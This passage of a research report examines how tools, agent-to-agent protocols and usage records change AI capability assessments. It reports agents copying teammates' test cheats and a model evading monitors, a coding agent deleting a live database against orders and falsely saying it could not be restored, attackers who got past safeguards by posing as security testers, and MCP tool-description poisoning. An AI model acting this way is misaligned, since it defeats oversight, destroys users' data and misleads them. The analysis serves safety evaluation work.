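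Anthropic's side-by-side comparison covers one of the others, a simulation of the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. With only the command line, Sonnet 3.5 stopped before it had found its target machines. With the toolkit, it took data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with only the command line in two of five attempts, but it is unclear how much data it took. Anthropic reports in its main text that the model took all of the simulated personal data, but lists only "2+ database files" in the comparison. Schneier (2026) quotes the main text at length in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*.

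In the system card, Anthropic interpreted the five failures as evidence of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out cyber operations mostly by itself, and therefore as a reason to expect less risk. But much weaker models had already succeeded on nine of the original ten networks with the toolkit, which Anthropic's own researchers had helped develop. The failures only showed what Sonnet 4.5 could do with a command line, so they were poor evidence of the most it could do.

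Anthropic's overall conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 could not substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks may still be right. The company had other evidence for it, including the model's near-zero scores on expert-level hacking challenges, and success against undefended simulations would not have been enough to disprove it. But one of the company's arguments depended on leaving out a tool that the testers knew about.

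The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two simulated attacks of its own. "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps through a company network, and "Cooling Tower" takes seven steps against an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The following month, AISI published results for a newer version of the model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

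AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Newer models got further, and each doubling of the computing an agent used also improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Even a tool that only saves effort is therefore useful to an attacker. If it let an agent do the same work with a quarter of the tokens, it would help about as much as quadrupling the token budget.

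The research organisation RAND found a similar jump on smaller hacking challenges. In an earlier study, help from 2025 models made no statistically significant difference to how people did on the challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the 4.6 versions of Sonnet and Opus. It solved every one in under an hour with little guidance, and it didn't need a special hacking toolkit. The model and the software around it had both changed since the first study, and the agent now did the work instead of people, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed.

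### How long the toolkit stayed ahead

L is the time between a model's first success with the toolkit and a later model's success without it. During that time, a test without the toolkit understates what people can do with the best available models. The estimates of L below use the date of the first paper and the release dates of the later models.

| Success | With the toolkit | With standard tools | L |
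|---|---|---|---|
| Any data from the Equifax simulation | January 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 4 months |
| The Equifax attack as Anthropic reported it | January 2025 | September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8 months |
| Most of the five networks that defeated Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | Later than September 2025 | More than 8 months |

The first row uses a very low threshold for success, because Sonnet 4 took only one file. The second row is the best single estimate, although two successes in five attempts is well short of what the toolkit achieved. The third row assumes that Anthropic's nine networks were among the original ten, which the descriptions suggest but do not quite establish.

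Without the toolkit, models reached a target on one network in ten in January 2025 and on at most four in nine that September, a rise of about four percentage points a month. As a rough estimate, at that pace they would have matched the toolkit's nine in ten after about 19 months, in August 2026. AISI's results from May 2026 suggest that they may have matched it sooner, but those results come from different networks. A reasonable range for L is therefore from eight months for one well-known attack up to a year and a half for the full set.

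The interval is longer when measured from a model's release. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and an updated version that October. Sonnet 4.5 came out 15 months after the first version and 11 months after the update. Anyone assessing Sonnet 3.5 at release would have had to allow for a toolkit first described in print three to seven months later, depending on the version.

The problem also remains when a newer model succeeds without the toolkit, because people can give the toolkit to the newer model too. By September 2025, tests with only a command line showed that Sonnet 4.5 could carry out the Equifax attack, but they still underestimated what the model could do on the harder networks.

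### Biological design software

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026, *DRYLAB-Bench*) compared models with and without specialist tools in biology. They gave 15 models 30 protein-design tasks with harmful goals, such as making a drug less effective. For each task, a model proposed three changes, each to a single building block of a protein. The researchers scored the proposals against 187,695 laboratory measurements that other scientists had published, so nobody had to make anything dangerous.

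Each model first answered without tools. It could then consult six programs that predict properties of altered proteins and revise its answer over up to four rounds. The score is the number of standard deviations by which a proposal exceeds the average measured change, in the direction of greater risk, so choosing at random would score about zero.

| Average over 15 models | Score |
|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 0.359 |
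| Up to four rounds, no tools | 0.371 |
| One round with tools | 0.407 |
| Up to four rounds with tools | 0.475 |

Thirteen of the 15 models improved between the first condition and the last. The average gain was 0.116 standard deviations, and the share of proposals that fell among the riskiest tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent. These gains are tiny compared with the jump from three networks to 37. Claude Fable 5 had by far the largest gain, but it refused 87 of its 90 requests, so its result depends on three answers. Without it, the average gain would be about 0.09 standard deviations.

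Even this gain may not come entirely from the tools, because the models with tools also had several chances to revise their answers. Wang and colleagues included the condition with extra rounds and no tools to separate the two effects, but found it too noisy to rely on. The average change from extra rounds was 0.012, but the changes for individual models had a standard deviation of 0.38. With 15 models, the standard error is 0.38/√15, or about 0.1, so extra rounds alone could plausibly account for all of the gain or none of it.

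In 372 of 861 runs, the agent requested no tool before submitting its first revised answer, although it had seen a preview of the tools' results. Wang and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning effort low to make the experiment practical. A determined user would probably have the agent use the tools and set a higher reasoning effort, so the gain could be larger in practice. However, the task covers only one computational step, and the scores don't show whether a complete design would work in a living organism.

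### Human experts as the comparison

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether agents can operate specialist design programs. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) divided the redesign of a viral protein into a planning task and eight further steps. Eleven human experts did three of the tasks for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than the experts' average on planning (0.88 against 0.55) and on choosing among finished designs (0.90 against 0.70), and matched it on using a design program (0.86).

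High scores on separate steps don't add up to a reliable whole. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates to estimate how often an agent would complete all of them, which for Gemini comes to

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 2.7 per cent

with the other four steps at 100 per cent. Its weakest steps were identifying the parts of the protein that had to stay the same and choosing a design strategy. Both depend mainly on biological knowledge and judgement, so a better design program would help with them only indirectly.

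*ABC-Bench*, an earlier SecureBio study by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), tested whether agents could write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and get past the screening of DNA orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, these agents had only general-purpose software, so their results show how far a model can get without specialist design tools. They don't measure what such tools would add.

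RAND studied an earlier stage, in which an agent must choose a tool and get it running. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that many of the seven models scored about 80 per cent when asked which program performs a given function. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project. In trials with two programs, most of the agents succeeded only some of the time, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. The study varied the model, the instructions and the software around the agent, but did not compare agents with and without the biological tool.

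None of these three studies compares the same model with and without specialist tools. None of the biology studies compares an agent restricted to a computer with the same agent when it can order laboratory work and learn from the results. Apart from *DRYLAB-Bench*, the closest to a controlled comparison is Anthropic's virus-shell test, which gave the same model different software and data.

Seven of the 15 models that Cai and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task. Because of such refusals, outside researchers often measure the tool skills of older or weaker models, while developers can test versions of their best models that don't refuse.

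The comparison with human experts instead tests whether an agent could replace scarce expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may reduce the expertise people need to use existing programs by choosing the program, running it and explaining the output. If so, the main effect may be that more people can use biological tools, even where the best possible design hardly improves. A test that scores only the quality of designs would not detect this wider access.

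### Two explanations and the margins they imply

A specialist tool may supply a capability that models will continue to lack on their own, or one that better models will have within months anyway.

In cybersecurity, the evidence mostly supports the second explanation. The toolkit made up for poor technical knowledge and unreliable execution, and Sonnet 4.5 was knowledgeable and reliable enough to succeed on some networks without it. Models might also make up for what they still lack by writing their own toolkits. Incalmo is about 8,000 lines of Python, well within the range of work people now give to coding agents.

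If tools bring capabilities forward, a developer can estimate the margin it needs from its own test results. Suppose its models gain r percentage points a month on a test with standard tools, and specialist tools are usually L months ahead. The margin should then be about

δ ≈ r × L

At a gain of two points a month, a lead of eight months comes to 16 points, on top of any allowance for tools that appear between tests. Testing more often reduces that allowance, but not the 16 points if each new test leaves out the specialist tool. Including the tool would make most of the 16 points unnecessary.

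The formula is only a rough guide. It would have failed badly for Singer and colleagues' networks in January 2025, because models without the toolkit had barely begun to succeed, so there was no trend from which to estimate r. A score near zero is the least reassuring when the missing tool might handle exactly the steps that cause every attempt to fail.

The biological evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. The small gain from tools in *DRYLAB-Bench* suggests that models already have much of what the six programs provide. Kimi-K3 scored 0.519 without tools, higher than 11 of the other 14 models scored with them. But newer general models did not reliably do better. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models in the study, had the lowest score without tools. This is weak evidence that general progress has stalled on these tasks, because GPT-6 Astra refused two-thirds of the requests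 and all the models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a low setting.

Laboratory services are the most likely example of something that models will continue to lack. A better model may predict the result of an experiment more accurately, but somebody still has to test a new design to find out whether the prediction was right. The developer can't use a trend in scores without laboratory access to estimate how much experimental results would add, so no value of L would give a sensible margin. The developer would have to test the model with real or simulated laboratory results, or restrict its use as though it had access to them.

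Even a lead of a few months can cause a lasting problem, because older models stay in use. An older model with the specialist toolkit may be as capable as a newer one without it but keep the lighter safeguards that its original assessment seemed to justify, which would give an attacker good reason to choose it.

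## Agent-to-agent protocols and experiments with several agents

An agent can hand work to another agent as well as to a tool, and the second agent has its own model, tools and permissions. Agent-to-agent protocols are standards for finding other agents and giving them tasks. Google published the best-known one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. If a model can call other agents, testing it with only its own tools doesn't show what it can do through them.

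### The card, the task and the reply

An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes the agent and explains how to reach it. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* uses a car repair shop as its example. The main part of such a garage's card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Hill Road Garage",
  "description": "Diagnoses and repairs cars.",
  "skills": [
    {
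      "id": "repair_car",
      "name": "Car repair",
      "description": "Find a fault in a car and repair it.",
      "tags": ["cars", "repair"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The rest of the card lists the agent's address, the versions of the protocol it supports and the formats it accepts. A customer's assistant reads the card and sends the garage a message that the car is rattling. The garage's agent can answer a simple question with a message. For longer work, it opens a task with an identifier, which the assistant uses to follow progress. The task can pause while the garage waits for more information or authorisation. The garage's agent returns any product of the work, such as a repair estimate, as an "artifact".

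The garage's agent may use a dozen MCP tools, but the assistant doesn't see them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the caller has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets companies work together without exposing private systems, but it leaves a tester with little to inspect.

An agent's declared skills are an incomplete guide to what it can do. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* defines a skill as a set of actions the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", so an accurate card can leave out whatever the agent does less reliably. A card can also contain false claims. Publishers can now sign their cards, but *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a signature only confirms who published the card and that nobody has altered it.

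### 150 organisations and 310 public cards

A2A 1.0, the protocol's first stable version, came out in March 2026. In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations tripled in a year. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, and the messaging app WeChat is connecting to such assistants in the same way.

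A2A has few rivals left. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025. Another standard, ANP, is designed for agents that find each other across the open internet using decentralised identities, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026).

Public agents are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 Agent Cards, about one per 116,000 domains. By comparison, the largest census of MCP found more than 110,000 servers. The probe would have missed cards that companies keep on internal networks or share only with partners, which probably account for most of the use that A2A's backers describe. Assistants that hire strangers' agents across the open internet are therefore still mostly a future possibility, though the protocol already allows them.

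### Reach through other agents

An agent's reach includes what its own tools can do and what the agents it can call can do. Those agents can call others, so reach is transitive. If agent i can call agents j, k and so on, its reach R(i) is roughly

R(i) = A(Tᵢ, Pᵢ) ∪ R(j) ∪ R(k) ∪ …

where A(Tᵢ, Pᵢ), as before, covers its own tools and permissions. An agent that appears at several points in the network counts only once.

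Suppose the customer's assistant can call the garage, and the garage can call a parts supplier:

| Agent | Its own tools | Skill on its card |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's assistant | Calendar, email | – |
| Garage | Fault scanner, repair manual, car lift | Find a fault in a car and repair it |
| Parts supplier | Stock list, payments, courier booking | Sell car parts |

A tester assessing the assistant can see its two tools and the garage's one declared skill. The garage's card doesn't mention its three tools or the supplier, so the tester can't see six of the eight tools. If the supplier later connects an MCP server for delivery drones, the assistant's reach grows again, even though neither the assistant nor the garage's card has changed.

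The formula can overstate this reach. The assistant can't make the supplier pay just anybody, because it must go through the garage, whose agent may order parts only for cars it is repairing. Each agent also acts under its own owner's permissions and can refuse a request. The formula can also understate reach, since an agent can combine the results of two others to do something neither would do alone. To tell how far the true reach differs from the formula's result, a tester would need to know each agent's instructions and permissions, but A2A keeps both private. Tracing a chain afterwards can also be difficult, and *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that companies need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

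A remote agent differs from an ordinary tool because it has a model doing the work. In the success rate C(m, s, T, e), the remote agent counts as one more tool in T, but a small model that passes a hard problem to a much stronger one may score as well as the stronger one. It is debatable whether this makes the small model's assessment wrong. Someone with access to both could take the problem straight to the stronger agent, so the small model would add little danger. The small model matters more if the stronger agent accepts requests only from certain partners, or would refuse the whole job but accept harmless-looking parts of it, as Fable 5.1 did in the tests of its safeguards.

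### Safety decisions in a team of nine

Even without outside agents, a group of agents may behave differently from the single agent that a developer tested. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and they repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

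One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 per cent goal, would have cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

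With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

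Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none looks after the whole. Teams ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it less often than a single agent did. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The explanation fits the recommender less well, because the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

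Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for safety, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. The experiment's main limit as a capability assessment is that a program that treated fewer patients also saved money. The teams mostly made a different trade-off, so their lower safety scores don't mean they were less able to write a good program.

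### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads between agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted 20,111 agents across 17 experiments.

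In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work. When an AI reviewer judged the cheat first and rejected it in nearly every case, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it still cheated. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

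Much of this effect doesn't depend on the presence of other agents. When an accepted cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when the same cheat appeared as a teammate's. Even with an empty record, a single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. A tester could therefore find much of the problem with one agent and a well-chosen file, but it is hard to know what to put in the file because other agents will write it after release.

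The results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the study provides more evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents that meet through A2A will often work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving several users with a team of agents, one for each user. They wrote 77 scenarios in which the users shared a scarce resource. The table gives the results for teams whose agents could send each other messages.

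| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

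In a fourth setting, the agents ordered food for groups and booked travel. The coordinator honored one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. With the group orders, agents often ordered before reading their messages. The request had reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent.

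Better instructions removed some of these losses. In the clinic, three added rules raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. A team's poor score may therefore result from poor elicitation, as a single model's can.

In these settings, a test of one agent would overestimate what a group achieves, giving a false alarm. Other groups do better than single agents. Paliskara and colleagues point out that OpenAI used many agents working together for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluid motion. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did.

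### Capability gained from strangers' agents

Srinivasan, Vaid and Paliskara and their colleagues all built the teams of agents they studied, and they mainly measured conduct or coordination. None of them measured how much more an agent could do when it could call strangers' agents over an open protocol. Another study, which Srinivasan and colleagues cite, looked more directly at dangerous capability. It found that an attacker could combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model completed reliably alone. But the attacker chose the models and divided up the work, so no agent had to find help itself.

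The closest experiment to transitive reach is Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues' *DecArena* (2026), which spreads more than 100,000 artificial tools over a network of agents. Each agent sees only its own tools and its immediate neighbours, so agents have to pass a request along until it reaches one with the right tool. Every tool depends on a secret key held by its owner, so a model can't work out the answer by itself or write a substitute for the tool. A task may need several tools, each using the output of the one before.

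Current models had trouble finding tools beyond their own part of the network. Cheng and colleagues then added a scaffold that learns which neighbour to ask, and task success rose by 48.5 percentage points. Like tool search, such a scaffold could be added after a model is assessed. The size of the gain may not carry over to real agents, because the artificial tools only turn one string of text into another and their owners have no reason to lie or charge money.

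Models may not look for help on their own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that served different people and could communicate only through messages. The agents had a directory, but they asked other agents for help only when the task instructions told them to.

Agents can also do worse on the same task when they have to go through others. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) tested agents on 18 customer-service tasks, changing only how the agent got access to facts, tools and permissions. The agent had direct access, went through one known intermediary, or had to discover which of six participants could help. Over 864 trials, all four models did worse when they had to find the right participant, although the drop was statistically clear for only two. The best model, gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded 65 per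 cent of the time in that condition, 11 points less than with the single intermediary. The participants were simulated, and some failures may have come from their inaccurate replies.

A tester could measure how much strangers' agents add to a model's capabilities by giving the model a command line and internet access, then comparing its success on dangerous tasks with and without a directory of A2A agents. Sending those tasks to strangers' agents would be irresponsible, so the tester would have to build substitute agents. The tester could copy realistic skills from public agent cards, but would have to guess the tools and permissions behind them. The owner of a real agent can also replace its model or connect new tools without changing the declared skills, so even an accurate substitute could soon be out of date.

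## Records of use and incident reports

Companies that run MCP servers or AI models can see which tools agents call, and a few publish figures. These figures, along with accounts of attacks and accidents, are the most direct evidence of what agents do with tools outside a test.

### Five million calls a day

Atlassian makes Jira, a program for tracking work, and Confluence, which stores company documents. In August 2026, Atlassian reported that agents made more than five million tool calls every working day through its MCP server, which had been generally available for less than six months. Over a million people used it each month, so the average user's agents made about five calls per working day.

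Nearly a third of the calls, or roughly 1.6 million a day, were writes, which create or change something, such as a task or its status. Action tools had a 65 per cent share in Stein's download figures, but those include tools that nobody calls. One company's server can't represent all the others, but agents may well read much more and change much less than the download figures suggest.

The users were also less technical than one might expect from the published tools, as 44 per cent of them worked outside software teams. Atlassian wrote all this to promote its product and doesn't say how many of the calls failed. It also claims that agents give 44 per cent more accurate answers with 48 per cent fewer tokens when they use its map of a company's people, projects and documents. That would be a large gain from a single server, but Atlassian doesn't describe how it made the comparison.

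Atlassian's server is public in that any customer can connect to it, but the records it gives access to are private. A tester with a trial account would see the same kinds of tool as a bank's employees but none of the bank's documents. Atlassian's figures cover only its own traffic, so they can't show whether the servers that companies build for their own staff handle more calls than public ones.

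### A million calls to Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers many more kinds of tool. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API that other businesses use to run its Claude models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the calls, so Claude classified them.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Software's share of tasks was probably smaller, because the sample counts calls, so a programming job with 200 file edits counts for far more than a restaurant booking that takes three calls.

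Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to do something irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent, although Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

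Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
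| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Some of these actions may have been simulations. Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether the trades went through. Still, the list is useful to testers because it includes laboratory work and trading, two of the gaps in the Mythos 5.1 tests. Records of use could help a developer decide which gap to fill first.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

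Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, ordinary use is a poor guide to the limits of a model's ability. A developer could find that nearly all its customers' agents do harmless work under supervision and still have set the wrong threshold, because C\* depends on the most capable use anyone makes of the model.

### Agents with the user's own accounts

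Consumer agents make permissions a concern for many more people. OpenAI launched Dots in late September 2026, a few weeks after Meta introduced its rival, Muse. According to WAM's *OpenAI debuts Dots AI agents in challenge to Meta's Muse agent* (2026), Dots could connect to 4,000 apps at launch. By early December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* listed more than 10,000 plugins. OpenAI may count apps and plugins differently, but the number of available connections had probably grown considerably in two months.

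Most of those plugins probably add little to what a dot can reach, because each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can use websites that have no plugin. The accounts that users connect matter more, and these can include email, calendar, files, and health and financial information. With the user's approval, a dot can fill in a saved password or pay through a digital wallet, and the user reviews every purchase.

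In one set of tests reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI connected Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, to plugin services it could act through. These tests measured whether Astra handled harmful requests safely, but not how much more it could do with the plugins than without them.

The company also monitors all tool use by outside customers of Astra for signs that the model is acting against their wishes. Unlike testing before release, this monitoring covers tools that appear afterwards. But it may detect a problem too late to prevent the damage. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

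### A spying campaign with ordinary tools

Incident reports, unlike usage figures, can establish a minimum for C\*, since C\* must be high enough to allow any dangerous result that somebody has achieved with the model. For each incident, it helps to ask whether the tool or its class was in the model's pre-release tests, whether the tool added an ability or only speed and scale, and whether testing with a wider set of tools would have changed the assessment.

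Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack. In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had connected the model to ordinary open-source security programs through MCP servers. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

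Anthropic's tests at about that time included tools of this class. The company doesn't name the version of Claude that the attackers used, but its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, included a command line with standard security programs. The attackers' own framework divided the operation into small tasks, kept track of progress and carried results from one session to the next. Singer and colleagues' toolkit did some of the same work, but Anthropic had left it out of those tests.

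Anthropic describes the framework as a matter of "integration rather than novel capabilities". At peak activity, the model made several requests per second, far more than a human team could. The state-backed group could presumably have hired enough skilled people, so it mainly gained speed and scale. The same framework could let someone without such people succeed where they would otherwise fail.

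Adding more security programs to the test tool set would therefore probably not have changed the assessment. A framework for coordinating them might have raised the measured success rate a lot, as one did in the simulated networks. But Anthropic already knew the danger was growing. In the announcement that accompanied the report, it noted that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

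The campaign doesn't prove that an assessment wrongly cleared the model. Anthropic's conclusion about Sonnet 4.5 concerned catastrophic attacks, and a few successful intrusions under human supervision don't contradict it. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The clearest failure was in the safeguards. The attackers posed as employees of security companies doing defensive tests and gave the model tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. A capability assessment that uses a model trained not to refuse can't detect that weakness.

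### Counting techniques

Anthropic later compared this group with other attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100.

The espionage group had a risk score of 100 but had used only 30 techniques. The median account had used 16, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of the software it had built around the model. A count of techniques thus has much the same weakness as a count of published tools, because neither measures how well an agent can combine them.

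However, the score includes Anthropic's judgement of who the attacker was and how much harm the activity did or could do, so it is not independent evidence for that conclusion. A state-backed group that broke into government systems would score highly whatever software it used. The comparison does show that the group's range of techniques was unremarkable.

Within a year, anybody could download a framework that did much of what the spies' framework did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found the same way of working among criminals, political activists and lone individuals as well as state-backed groups. In one criminal case, an intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of an organisation's cloud systems in about three hours.

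These attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to do harmful cyber work. An assessment of an Opus model based on the attack software available at its release would have needed revision once the public frameworks spread.

### A deleted database

Accidents raise a different problem, because the agent does something its user never wanted. In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin described the episode publicly, and Replit's chief executive apologised.

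Developers routinely test models with command lines and databases, so the underlying model was very probably tested with such tools, though on data that nobody needed. Access to the database let the agent delete data, but no tester would have doubted that a model with such access could do this. Testing with more kinds of tools would therefore not have changed a capability assessment. The failures were the agent's conduct and the decision to let it write to a live database.

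Developers can test for such conduct before release, and OpenAI does. Its system card for GPT-5.6 has sections on avoiding accidental destruction of data and on asking users for confirmation. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the previous model's system card, Mowshowitz calls unexpected deletion the most common serious failure in practice. He reports that such incidents in OpenAI's test had fallen by about two-thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex, and that the user could now recover the data about half the time.

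GPT-5.5 also asked for confirmation in 94 per cent of the general cases where it should have, and in nearly all of those that involved financial transactions or important messages. Mowshowitz worries that this caution may not extend to dangers the testers didn't think to include. Third-party tools add to that concern. A model may recognise that a command to drop a database table is dangerous, but a new MCP tool called `sync_records` could delete files as a side effect that isn't in its description. Testing with a wider set of tools would show whether the model is careful with tools it has never seen.

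Developers can also turn records of use into tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are more varied than most test writers could invent, but they come from one company's employees using the tools they already had.

### Insecure servers and more capable models

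In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published security guidance titled *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which concludes that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. Many servers don't check who is connecting, and those that do often can't give one user read access and another write access. A server can also change what it does after a user has approved it, without getting approval again.

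In one of the NSA's examples, researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server they had written. The malicious server looked harmless when they installed it, then changed its tool description after its second use. The new description misled the agent into handing over the user's messages. In another example, users of a GitHub server gave it access to all their code, so an attacker could get an agent to copy private code into a public project.

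Both flaws changed who could direct the model's actions, but not its success rate C on any given task or the actions A(T, P) that its tools and permissions allowed. If attackers take over an agent that can read a company's email, they gain its access to the email, even if the model is weak and its capability assessment was entirely correct. The number of insecure servers therefore does not measure how wrong capability assessments are.

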